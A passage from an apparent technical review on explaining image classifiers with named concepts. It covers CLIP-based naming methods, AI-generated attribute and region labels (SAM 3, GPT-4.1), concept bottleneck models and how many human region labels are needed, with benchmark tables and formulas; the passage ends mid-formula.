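Each column of $W$ is then a pattern of channels that corresponds to one phrase. For a new picture, LAD keeps $W$ fixed and computes how much of each pattern is present at each cell, which gives a heat map for each phrase. This last step does not use CLIP. Older methods learn both tables from the features, so their patterns have no names.

The tests add and remove concepts and track the classifier's performance. A higher score is better for both adding and removing, unlike with the deletion scores for saliency maps. FACE, a method that doesn't name its patterns, also fits them to the classifier's outputs.

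| Images | LAD, insertion | LAD, deletion | FACE, insertion | FACE, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 500 classes | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.972 | 0.880 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| Retinas | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.980 | 0.863 |
| Skin lesions | 0.980 | 0.418 | 0.790 | 0.254 |

So LAD's patterns capture much of what the classifier uses, at least in the first three rows. When Akash and colleagues had the method learn $S$ from the features instead of taking it from CLIP, the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the language is functional, not just cosmetic.

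CLIP's maps clearly help the decomposition, but these scores don't measure whether the names are correct. Shuffling the 25 phrases among the 25 patterns after fitting would leave every insertion and deletion score unchanged. FACE also reaches 0.939 without any language, so a high score doesn't require the right words. A more informative comparison would build $S$ from phrases that belong to a different class. If the deletion score stayed near 0.9, the maps would be helping for some reason other than the meaning of the phrases.

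Some names matched the highlighted regions poorly. For skin lesions, many maps formed a ring around the lesion, with names such as "skin irregularity", and missed the pigmented centre that a dermatologist would examine. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and "cold blooded" highlighted the rocks and water around a crocodile. The deletion score on the transformer was 0.02, partly because removing patch features hardly affects this kind of network's output. Akash and colleagues report both results as limitations. Like TextCAM and CE-FAM, LAD has no results from users, so nobody has shown that its names help people predict or correct a classifier.

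### The names depend on the list

All three CLIP-based methods choose from a list of phrases, so they can name only what is on it. TextCAM used a broad list from ChatGPT for ImageNet and a list of 590 colour, shape and texture words for DomainNet. The DomainNet list included neither grass nor watermarks, so TextCAM could not have used it to report that a network relied on either.

Users would rarely notice that a phrase is missing. Suppose a horse classifier relies on a watermark in the corner of the picture. GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to propose "text watermark" when it lists the visual features of a horse. LAD would still try to reconstruct the features in that corner, and would assign them to whichever phrases had suitable maps, perhaps "grassy field". LAD's filter makes this error more likely because it ranks the proposed phrases by their similarity to the average picture of the class, which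 favours typical features.

A longer list helps only up to a point. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, a 2024 paper, explained the final-layer channels of a ResNet50 with three lists and measured how well the explanations predicted the channels' activity. A list of 8,438 terms, including class names and Broden labels, gave an average correlation of 0.377. The 20,000 most common English words gave 0.356, and the 1,000 ImageNet class names gave 0.338. The longest list may have done worse than the 8,438-term list because it lacked precise terms and contained more noise. Changing the naming model mattered at least as much. With the 8,438-term list, the correlation was 0.324 using CLIP and 0.377 using SigLIP, a newer image-text model.

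With LAD, using 100 phrases per class instead of 25 raised the deletion score from 0.902 to 0.956, but a hundred phrases are too many for most people to check. Kuroki and Yamasaki also warn that irrelevant phrases in a large set can rank near the top.

The choice of pictures also affects the names. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) applied Network Dissection to the same network with two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 channels that were strongly active with either dataset, 69 got very different names. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both concepts, so few of the disagreements can be explained by a channel having two meanings. Network Dissection uses human-drawn outlines instead of CLIP, but TextCAM's directions also depend on which pictures activate a channel most.

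### Whose associations does the name describe?

The main objection to all these methods is that the name may reflect the image-text model's associations instead of the classifier's. If CLIP links beaches with umbrellas, a classifier that responds to sand may get the explanation "umbrella", and the user would mistake CLIP's association for the classifier's.

Part of the problem is that phrases overlap in CLIP's space. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, compared the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The average cosine similarity between two names was 0.59, and no pair was below 0.09. Many saliency methods for image-text models are roughly linear in the phrase's vector, and for these the overlap carries over to the map. If $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors for "dog" and "cat", then

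$$M_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta\; M_{\text{dog}} + M_{\text{rest}},$$

where $M_{\text{rest}}$ comes from the part of "cat" that "dog" doesn't share. In a picture of a dog, the map for "cat" can therefore highlight the dog. The weights in CE-FAM's maps are also linear in the phrase's vector, so the same reasoning applies to them until the final step sets negative values to zero.

An average of 0.59 probably overstates the confusion between names. Nearly all phrases may have some of this overlap in common, which would raise every score by a similar amount without changing the ranking. The shared overlap can still make the map of an absent concept look convincing. Bilgiç and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting from the phrase's vector whatever it shares with a chosen set of distracting phrases, but this requires knowing which phrases might distract.

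Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models that, like CE-FAM, learn to read concepts from a frozen network's features with an image-text model as the teacher. Write $\tilde c(x)$ for the teacher's label, $c^*(x)$ for the true one and $f(x)$ for the features. They show that training still leads to the right concept if

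$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0,$$

meaning that the teacher's errors have no systematic relation to the features. Random mistakes cancel out. If the teacher reports a boat whenever there is water, the mistakes don't cancel, and the concept called "boat" becomes partly a water detector.

One experiment tested this on computer-drawn shapes with known colours and textures. A model trained with 25% of the true labels flipped at random still got 98% of the concepts right, while one trained on labels from CLIP got 56% right. The final classifier was at least 99% accurate in both cases, so its accuracy did not reveal the errors in the concepts. CLIP learned mostly from photographs, which are unlike shapes on a white background, so its labels may be better on ordinary pictures. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat accurate predictions as evidence that the concept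 names are right.

Yang and colleagues tested the naming method LaViSE on a network with random weights. The share of correct concepts among its top five words was 0.9%, compared with 22.6% for the trained network, so the names depend on the classifier's features. But the test can't detect consistent misnaming, such as always calling a trained network's features for sand "umbrella".

Zhao and colleagues point out that TextCAM takes its weights directly from the saliency method. This is an advantage because the channels most important to the class have the most influence on the text. However, the direction for each channel can still be wrong, and any such error directly affects the explanation.

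Kuroki and Yamasaki acknowledge that CLIP limits what CE-FAM can express, and that prominent image features tend to obscure finer ones. They expect better image-text models to help. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP raised the average hit rate from 24.7% to 29.5%, with the best of four maps chosen during evaluation. Better models should make fewer mistakes about what is in a picture, but that would not show what the classifier used.

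LAD has the most developed reply. Akash and colleagues argue that the classifier's features determine which phrases are kept, because a phrase gets little weight if its map doesn't help reconstruct those features. In 50 pictures, the phrases' scores were fairly uniform before the fit and much more spread out after it. This shows that the fit changes CLIP's scores, but not that it corrects them. If CLIP's map for "whiskers" peaks on the eyes, the fit will attach the classifier's eye features to the word "whiskers" and may give the phrase a large weight.

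That reply has another gap. The contribution LAD prints next to each phrase is the phrase's share in reconstructing the features, and the formula does not include the classifier's final layer. The shape and colour classifiers in the CLEVR experiment differed only in that layer, so with the same phrases and training pictures, LAD would print identical contributions for both. LAD's deletion test uses the final layer and could tell them apart. TextCAM's weights and CE-FAM's contributions also depend on the final layer, so they are better designed for this question.

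Editing the picture tests a name more directly, for example by recolouring the misclassified bunting's yellow regions blue instead of covering them. If the classifier then classified the bird correctly, "yellow" would be a well-supported explanation, whichever model had produced the word.

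## Can AI systems supply the missing labels?

An AI system can draw the region masks that Segment Attribution Tables need, or it can give yes-or-no answers about whole images, which are enough to train an attribute predictor or a concept bottleneck model. Machine-drawn masks now come fairly close to human ones, at least for things with ordinary names, but yes-or-no answers about attributes agree with human labels much less consistently.

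### Region masks from a short phrase

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object in a picture. Training it required a huge number of masks, so people and models shared the labelling:

1. One model proposes noun phrases for an image. In later rounds it also proposes phrases that don't apply but are likely to fool SAM 3, which Carion and colleagues call hard negatives.
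2. The current version of SAM 3 draws a mask around each object that seems to match a phrase.
3. A verifier accepts or rejects each mask.
4. A verifier checks whether any matching object still lacks a mask.
5. People correct the cases that fail this last check by adding, removing or editing masks.
6. Carion and colleagues retrain SAM 3 on the new data and repeat the process.

People did all the checking for the first 4.3 million pairs of an image and a phrase. Carion and colleagues then used those decisions to train Llama 3.2, a model that handles both text and images, to do the same checks. This roughly doubled the speed of the process and let people focus on the hardest cases.

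The resulting dataset has 5.2 million images, 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. That is more than the roughly 34 million outlines it would take to cover ImageNet in as much detail as CUB. Another dataset, which the models labelled without human involvement, has 1.4 billion masks.

Carion and colleagues tested whether the process can work without people in a new subject area. They removed all food and drink pictures from the training data of both SAM 3 and the verifiers, then added food pictures back with different kinds of labels. Labels from SAM 3 and the verifiers alone were slightly less useful than labels that people had also worked on, but caught up as the amount of data grew. Labels that neither people nor the verifiers had checked were far less useful. However, food is a common subject of photographs, and the check for missing masks usually needed some human labels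 in a new area.

Carion and colleagues compare SAM 3 with people by multiplying two scores. The presence score is the correlation between the model's and people's answers about whether a phrase applies to an image at all, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The mask score measures how well the outlines match in images where the phrase applies.

| Labeller | Presence | Masks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
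| A person | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 65.9 | 54.0 |
| SAM 3 with AI verifiers | 0.87 | 71.1 | 62.3 |

The best earlier system in the comparison scored 24.6, so SAM 3 is a large improvement. The verifiers close nearly half of the remaining gap. People don't agree with each other perfectly either, probably in part because many phrases are ambiguous. A "mirror" may or may not include its frame, and people disagree about what counts as "large".

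### When the phrase describes an attribute

For a part such as a beak, a mask is what a Segment Attribution Table needs. A mask adds much less for colours and patterns, since the masks for "striped cat" and "ginger cat" are identical if the cat is both. SAM 3 can still provide a yes-or-no label for these attributes by accepting or rejecting each phrase, so rejecting phrases correctly matters more here than outlining objects precisely.

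SAM 3 makes this decision by multiplying two numbers. It computes a match score $\sigma(d_i)$ for each candidate object $i$ and a single presence score $\sigma(p)$ for the whole image, both between 0 and 1. It keeps a candidate only if

$$s_i = \sigma(d_i)\,\sigma(p) \ge 0.5 .$$

If the match score is 0.9 and the presence score is 0.3, their product is 0.27 and SAM 3 returns nothing. A low presence score therefore removes every mask in the image, however well SAM 3 has located the object.

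Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found that this happens often and depends on the wording. They ran SAM 3 on photographs that all contained the thing in question. They also took a map that SAM 3 computes before it applies the presence score and measured its overlap with the true region, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Photographs of | Phrase | Accepted | Overlap of the earlier map |
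|---|---|---|---|
| Glass objects | "glass" | 93% | 0.878 |
| Glass objects | "see-through object" | 1% | 0.840 |
| Camouflaged animals | the animal's name | 67% | 0.797 |
| Camouflaged animals | "camouflaged animal" | 6% | 0.767 |

SAM 3 locates the glass almost equally well with the noun or with "see-through object", but it rejects "see-through object" nearly every time. The noun did better in all 18 pairs of phrases that Wu and colleagues compared, and an updated version, SAM 3.1, had similar acceptance rates. An analyst who used "see-through object" to label these photographs would conclude that almost none of them showed anything transparent.

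Forcing the presence score to 1 recovers many of the lost masks. On one set of camouflaged animals, it raised the overlap for "camouflaged object" from 0.010 to 0.469. But it also removes SAM 3's main way of indicating that a concept is absent, so it doesn't help with yes-or-no labels. Wu and colleagues instead retrained the presence decision on images they knew lacked the concept. Results from Carion and colleagues also suggest that this kind of data helps. Training with 30 hard negatives per image instead of none raised the presence score from 0.44 to 0.68, while the mask score hardly changed.

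These results may not apply to every adjective. The noun in "see-through object" is very vague, which could be part of the problem. Carion and colleagues designed SAM 3 for phrases like "red apple" and "striped cat", which may work better, but Wu and colleagues did not test ordinary colours or patterns.

### Masks for phrases that don't apply

SAM 3 also makes the opposite mistake. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to give one object a misleading property, then prompted segmenters with a phrase that fitted that property but not the object. An AI image editor made 48,423 such pictures, and human reviewers kept the 2,146 that were realistic and clear enough. The benchmark, CAFE, has three kinds of edit. The last column shows the results when GPT-5.5, OpenAI's general-purpose model, used SAM 3 as a tool and checked its masks.

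| What changed | Example | Misleading phrase | SAM 3 accepts | With GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface pattern | suitcase with giraffe markings | "giraffe" | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Surroundings | teddy bear in the snow | "polar bear" | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Material | aeroplane made of cloud | "real airplane" | 66.3% | 29.2% |
| All edits | – | – | 21.2% | 13.5% |

Nearly all accepted masks covered the edited object, so a user who checked only the outlines would have found little wrong. Material caused by far the most errors. In 37.8% of those cases, SAM 3 accepted the wrong phrase and also failed to outline the object when given the right one, such as "cloud". It evidently relied more on the object's shape than on its material.

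This result casts doubt on using SAM 3 to label attributes such as "wooden" or "metallic". SAM 3 may have responded to the noun in "real airplane" and largely ignored the adjective. If so, it might also match a plastic chair to the prompt "wooden chair". CAFE doesn't test this directly, and 66.3% surely overstates the error rate on ordinary photographs, because aeroplanes made of cloud are rare.

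The low error rate for surface patterns shows only that SAM 3 can tell objects apart, since it seldom mistakes a patterned suitcase for a giraffe. An analyst would want to know whether it accepts "spotted suitcase" and rejects "striped suitcase" when shown a spotted one, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

Older segmenters varied widely in how often they accepted misleading phrases. OpenSeeD accepted only 14.9%, fewer than SAM 3, but it was also worse at outlining objects when given the right phrase. Grounded SAM 2, which combines a phrase-based detector with an earlier version of SAM, accepted 94.5%. Explanations deserve little trust if they rely on a segmenter that accepts most misleading phrases to decide which attributes are present, even when its masks are accurate.

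### Comparing machine labels with human ones

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested yes-or-no labels more directly. They had three models label datasets that already had attribute labels, using the same attribute lists. The models were CLIP; Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes; and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. The datasets were CUB, CelebA and Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with 42 attributes such as colours and shapes.

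The table gives precision and then recall, each averaged over the attributes. Precision falls when a model reports attributes that the existing labels mark as absent, and recall falls when it misses attributes marked as present.

| Labeller | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

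The models' clearest failure is on Shapes3D, because the program that drew the scenes also supplied the true labels. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models did badly because the drawings look unlike their training data, since the models can surely recognize red or a cube in more familiar images. On CelebA, some of the disagreement must come from the human labels, which contain many errors.

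Grounding DINO's 97% agreement with CUB's usual labels may reflect each bird's species rather than what the photograph shows. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that the standard labelling procedure with Grounding DINO first assigns each attribute to certain classes, then looks for it only in pictures of those classes. If Debole and colleagues kept this step, the species lists would have ruled out most wrong answers before the detector processed a picture. CUB's usual labels are also class-level, so every photograph of a species has the same labels, whichever attributes are visible.

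### A thousand labels for 14 cents

De Santis and colleagues built their own labelling process around GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a classifier's features as a list of values, most of which are zero for any one image. Each value represents a candidate concept. To name it, they give GPT-4.1 ten images in which the value is high, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten in which it is zero. This is much the same job as a person does when naming what a saliency map highlights.

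De Santis and colleagues treat the name as a hypothesis, so they have GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images for each concept. The value is high in about half of these images, and about a quarter are similar images in which it is zero. They show GPT-4.1 a grid of 25 images at a time, along with 25 reference images that strongly activate the value. A new concept bottleneck model then learns each concept only from the images that GPT-4.1 labeled for it.

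This costs $0.14 per concept, or about $370 for the 2,648 concepts that the method found for ImageNet. A person who took five seconds per answer and earned $10 an hour would cost about $14 per concept, a hundred times as much. Labelling only 1,000 images, less than 0.1% of ImageNet's training set, also saves money.

To see how good the labels are, De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label CUB photographs for 293 attributes, with 25 photographs for each.

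| What GPT-4.1 saw | Agreement with CUB's workers |
|---|---|
| Attribute name and a grid of 25 photographs | 65.9% |
| The same, plus reference images | 69.5% |
| Reference images and one photograph at a time | 74.0% |

Reference images help, and so does showing the AI system one photograph at a time, though that would raise the cost of labeling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. De Santis and colleagues caution that CUB's labels are noisy, which limits how closely the AI system's labels could agree with them.

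A bigger problem is that answering "no" every time would give about 90% agreement, well above GPT-4.1's 74.0%, because only about one in ten of CUB's labels is a "yes". De Santis and colleagues say they chose the photographs at random, so unless their sample had many more "yes" labels than usual, the agreement is poor. The comparison between rows is still useful.

In a related test, GPT-4.1 reported an attribute in 19.8% of the photographs labelled as not having it. If 10 of 100 photographs showed a red crown, GPT-4.1 would wrongly report one in about 18 of the other 90 at this rate. Most of its "yes" labels would then be wrong, even if it found all ten red crowns. Some of the reports counted as errors in the test may be correct, because the workers overlooked attributes too. The labelling process also reduces the problem because half of its images come from those that activate the concept,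 where a "yes" is more likely to be true.

The choice of model also matters. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model, the names became more generic and the number of distinct ImageNet concepts fell from 2,648 to 1,768. The resulting model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.8%.

### Newer models

CLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4.1 are all well behind the models available in late 2026, so their results understate what a current model could do. In CAFE, the newer GPT-5.5 more than halved the errors about material, but it made slightly more errors than SAM 3 alone when the surroundings were misleading.

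*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, used the open model Qwen3.6 to judge generated pictures that people had also judged. In four of the five experiments with three human annotators, Qwen3.6 agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. In the fifth, which compared the effects of a concept and its context, Qwen3.6 agreed with the annotators 49% of the time, while they agreed with each other 79% of the time. This changed one success rate from 87.5% to 37.5%. Qwen3.6's labels also gave noticeably different figures for how often a colour had spread to the wrong part of the picture, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

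This is encouraging evidence that a current model can replace a human annotator for many visual questions. The evidence is weaker for attribute labels, because the experiments asked a few specific questions about generated pictures rather than labelling ordinary photographs with a long list of attributes. Human labels were still needed to identify which of the five experiments to distrust.

### Accurate classes from meaningless concepts

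As with CLIP's labels for computer-drawn shapes, Debole and colleagues found that a model can classify photographs well even when its concepts are wrong. On CUB, a model trained on CLIP's scores identified species almost as well as one trained on the dataset's labels (F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.69), but it did far worse on concepts (0.25 against 0.91). The 0.25 is hard to interpret because they say guessing would score 0.5 on the concept measure, but the gap is very wide.

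Schmalwasser and colleagues explain how this can happen. They replaced the concept scores with meaningless random mixtures of a network's features and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose as they added more random concepts. Models with real concept names did only marginally better than models of the same size with random concepts.

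The reason is that a classifier can undo the mixing. Suppose a network's features $a$ vary in only $m$ independent ways, so that $a = Uz$ for a fixed table $U$ and a list $z$ of $m$ numbers. Let $P$ be a random table that turns the features into $K$ concept scores, $c = Pa$. If $K$ is at least $m$, the original features are almost always recoverable:

$$a = U(PU)^{+}c,$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised form of matrix inversion. This is like solving $K$ equations for $m$ unknowns. The final classifier can then do whatever the original network did, and the names of the concepts make no difference.

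De Santis and colleagues ran a similar test with random words, using Grounding DINO to search CUB photographs for phrases such as "bird pizza". They followed the standard procedure, which assigns each phrase to certain species. The resulting model was about as accurate as the original network with only one or two concepts per prediction. A phrase that can be positive only for one species is almost a label for that species, whatever the phrase means. When they searched for every phrase in every photograph, accuracy fell substantially. With their own method, real concepts beat random words when each prediction used three to five concepts, but the advantage had largely disappeared at ten.

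A better test replaces the learned final classifier with the correct rule for deriving classes from concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues could do this for their computer-drawn shapes, because shape, colour and texture define each class. A model trained on Grounding DINO's labels classified every picture correctly with the learned classifier but only 4% with the correct rule, barely above guessing. Its concept accuracy was still 85%, perhaps because most concepts are absent from any one picture, so "absent" is usually the right answer. Grounding DINO had rarely detected the concepts that were present.

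### When correcting a concept makes the prediction worse

If each score in a concept bottleneck model measures the concept it is named after, correcting the scores should improve the final prediction. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring What Matters*, using drawings of two types of fictional robots that differ in their body parts. A program draws each robot, so the true concept labels are known exactly without human labeling.

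Researchers trained four kinds of concept model on the true labels and on labels from CLIP, then replaced every concept value the model was unsure of with the true one. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88% on this task.

| Model | True labels, before and after correction | CLIP labels, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 77.6%, 85.7% | 71.9%, 53.6% |
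| Concept embedding model | 85.8%, 87.6% | 84.8%, 84.8% |
| ProbCBM | 86.1%, 86.1% | 82.1%, 73.8% |
| ECBM | 74.0%, 84.3% | 83.8%, 72.9% |

When the concept bottleneck model trained on CLIP's labels was given accurate corrections, its accuracy fell from 71.9% almost to the level of a coin flip. This isn't a clean comparison, because the version for CLIP labels also has a different design. But ProbCBM and ECBM, two variants that kept the same design throughout, also lost about 8 and 11 points. The concept embedding model was unaffected, mainly because its predictions were seldom uncertain and so it received few corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same kind of drop on two real datasets.

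To find the cause, they rounded each model's concept scores to 0 or 1, so that 0.7 became 1 and 0.2 became 0. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model marks as present, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The final classifiers evidently relied on the exact scores, which carried information about the robot's type beyond the named body part. A saliency map translated with such scores could be labeled "pointy feet" even though the score also depended on something else. Rounding the scores needs no attribute labels, so any analyst can use it to check a model trained on machine labels.

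Skirzyński and colleagues also had a language model make the corrections. It answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, the same as a simulated expert. For the concept bottleneck model trained on true labels, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly, but the language model did no better than guessing on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for knees alone, the improvements swapped too. An average accuracy of 80% can hide chance-level accuracy on the attribute that matters most, so an analyst has to check machine labels against human ones for each attribute.

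## How few human labels are enough?

A model can predict an attribute correctly from the wrong part of the picture. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024), a concept bottleneck model gave a bird an 86.4% chance of having a grey forehead, and still gave it 82.7% after the bird's head was removed from the picture. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) measured this across CUB by blacking out body parts. Blacking out the part an attribute describes changed the attribute's score by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107.

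More image-level labels may not fix this, and a theorem by Raman and colleagues shows why. Suppose that $s$ other attributes serve as clues to the one a model should predict. Each clue is present in at least a share $\beta$ of the pictures, and when it is present, it gives the right answer with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. Then a predictor that uses only the clues can have an error of at most

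$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s .$$

With ten clues that are each present in 30% of pictures and right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08, where the second term assumes that the clues occur independently. A model could therefore get "yellow belly" right in 92% of pictures without using the belly, and image-level labels would reward this. Labels that show where the attribute is can penalise it, but they cost more, so it matters how many a model needs.

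### A lenient test of location

Huang and colleagues proposed the Concept Trustworthiness Score (CTS) to measure whether an attribute's evidence comes from the right place. For each picture that shows the attribute, they draw a heat map of the attribute's score and centre a square of 90 by 90 pixels on its peak. In their version, the square has to contain the whole annotated part. Yan and colleagues count a hit if it merely touches the part:

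$$\mathrm{CTS} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x\in I_c}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{square}_c(x)\text{ touches region}_c(x)\big],$$

where $C$ is the number of attributes and $I_c$ is the set of pictures that show attribute $c$. For CUB, where the annotated part is a single point, the two versions amount to the same thing.

The test is lenient. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the peak can miss the region by up to 45 pixels, a fifth of the width, and still count as a hit. If the region is well inside the picture, a peak placed at random would hit about 29% of the time for a region 30 pixels across and 72% for one 100 pixels across. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that near misses count, such as a peak on the chin for an attribute of the lips. On CelebA, where the face fills most of the picture, one model trained without any region labels scored 91.3%.

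### Training the maps on regions

The model that Yan and colleagues built is called EA-CBM, for Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model. It divides a picture into 16 by 16 cells, and CLIP's image network supplies a list of 1,024 numbers, $F(p)$, for each cell $p$. Every attribute $c$ has a filter $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, which give a map and a score:

$$e_c(p) = w_c\cdot F(p) + b_c, \qquad z_c = \frac{1}{256}\sum_p e_c(p).$$

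A linear classifier then predicts the class from the scores. This resembles a class activation map in which every channel has a name.

Ordinary losses for the attributes and the class apply to every picture that has those labels. Three further losses apply only to pictures with region labels:

1. The matching loss averages the features inside the region, $r$, and compares them with every filter. It is low when the region's own filter fits best: $-\log\big[\exp(\cos(r,w_c)/\tau)\,/\,\sum_d \exp(\cos(r,w_d)/\tau)\big]$, where $\tau$ is a constant.
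2. The grounding loss penalises negative values of the map inside the region and positive values outside it. Inside and outside count equally, however small the region is.
3. The perturbation loss replaces the region with a mixture of blurred image and noise, then does the same to control regions of similar size elsewhere on the object. It is low when the attribute's score falls for the right region and stays the same for the controls.

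The matching loss has a drawback for telling attributes apart. If a wing is both red and striped, the loss for "red wing" treats "striped wing" as a wrong answer, even though both describe the same region. This probably evens out over many pictures, but the three losses still don't teach the model which property of the wing each filter should detect, so it needs attribute labels for that.

Removing all three losses lowered the CTS by 35 to 81 points across six datasets, while class accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points. The next table shows results on CUB for different combinations of these losses. The last column gives the share of cases in which removing the correct region lowered the attribute's score more than removing a control region did, so 50% would be chance level.

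| Region losses used in training | CTS | Right region mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Perturbation only | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

With matching and grounding alone, nearly every map peaked in the right place, but the scores didn't depend on that place any more than before. This is possible because CLIP's image network passes information between cells, so the features at the wing can encode what the head looks like. The perturbation loss made the scores depend on the right part, but the maps still peaked elsewhere. A high CTS is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, and a removal test should accompany it.

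The 96.1% is more convincing because the removal test used a different fill from the one in training, although both tests still cover up a region. The result was weaker on PACO-LVIS, the set of everyday objects and their parts, where the right region mattered more in 78.2% of cases, even with all three losses.

### Labels on 5% of the images

Yan and colleagues then kept attribute and region labels for a random 5% of the training images and only class labels for the rest. They compared EA-CBM with the same model trained on the same labels but without the region losses. Attribute precision in the table is mean average precision.

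| Dataset | Images with labels | CTS with region losses | CTS without | Attribute precision, 5% labelled | Attribute precision, all labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 619 | 68.8% | 39.9% | 78.8 | 88.5 |
| Pascal-Part | 260 | 80.9% | 34.8% | 80.7 | 90.1 |
| MonuMAI | 53 | 67.9% | 48.2% | 47.2 | 81.5 |
| FunnyBirds | 2,250 | 98.4% | 30.6% | 97.4 | 99.4 |
| CUB | 200 | 85.5% | 13.4% | 23.0 | 32.0 |
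| CelebA | 1,187 | 99.8% | 62.4% | 63.4 | 73.2 |

For CUB, 5% means 200 photographs, an average of one per species. The experiment also used labels on 5% of the 2,000 validation images, which are used to decide when to stop training, so the total is about 300. At five seconds per answer, answering CUB's 28 attribute questions for 300 photographs would take about 12 hours, and marking the 15 body parts would take about 6 more. Answering the attribute questions for the whole dataset would take 460 hours.

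The region losses evidently make good use of a few labels, but the last two columns show that 5% of the labels is enough for location and much less adequate for attributes. On MonuMAI, the dataset of building facades, attribute precision fell from 81.5 to 47.2. On CUB, where a random ranking would score roughly 10, it fell from 32.0 to 23.0. With a quarter of CUB labelled, the CTS was within 2 points of its final value, but attribute precision was still 3 points short and rising.

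A likely reason is that location is easier to learn. CUB's 278 attributes with regions share only 15 body parts, so a model that has learned where wings are can get a hit for every wing attribute, even if it can't tell red from brown. Every photograph with a visible wing helps the model learn where wings are, but an attribute that occurs in 1% of photographs will appear in only about two of the 200.

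These results come from one run per setting, and they depend on a strong pretrained network. When Yan and colleagues used an older, smaller version of CLIP, with labels on every training image, the CTS on CUB was 76.2% instead of 98.4%. Species accuracy was 54.3%, well below the 67.1% of a plain linear classifier on the same features.

When every image has attribute labels, marking regions on even a few images helps. On CUB, adding regions to 200 photographs raised the CTS from 17.8% to 81.7%, while attribute precision stayed near 32.

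### Doing without regions

Huang and colleagues tried to make a model locate attributes more accurately without labelling any regions. Their model compares small patches of the picture with learned examples of parts. They also sorted the attributes into ten groups by body part, and trained the model to place attributes from the same group in the same region and attributes from different groups in different regions. Sorting a list takes far less work than marking photographs. On CUB pictures cropped to the bird, their model had a CTS of 42% to 71%, depending on the network, compared with 12% to 26% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The gain may not carry over to other set-ups, since the same design scored only 27.6% when Yan and colleagues rebuilt it with CLIP.

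*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also builds its own concept maps from image-level labels. It computes one map per attribute, much as EA-CBM does, but combines the maps with a summary of the whole image before scoring the attributes, so part of a score can come from the summary instead of the map. On RIVAL10, which has outlines for 18 attributes, SL-CBM got 90.2% of attributes right, against 85.7% for an earlier model built on CLIP. Its maps overlapped slightly less with the true regions (16.2% against 17.1%), and more than half of the area they highlighted lay outside the right region. All 21,098 training images had attribute labels. In tests by Yan and colleagues, SL-CBM's CTS on CUB was 24.3%, far below the 85.5% that EA-CBM reached with 200 labelled photographs. Giving a model a map for each attribute apparently does little to locate the attributes unless the maps are also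 trained to highlight the right regions.

*Concepts Worth Having*, by Debole and colleagues, describes VH-CBM, a method for recognising attributes from few labels. It takes human labels for a small number of images and spreads them to the rest through the embedding space of a pretrained model such as CLIP. It doesn't use CLIP's own attribute predictions, which are often wrong. The assumption is that CLIP may be wrong about whether "red" applies to a given picture but still places similar pictures close together.

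A Gaussian process does the spreading. This statistical method predicts a picture's label from labelled pictures nearby and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Apart from a scale factor, the similarity of two pictures with embeddings $z$ and $z'$ is

$$K(z,z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

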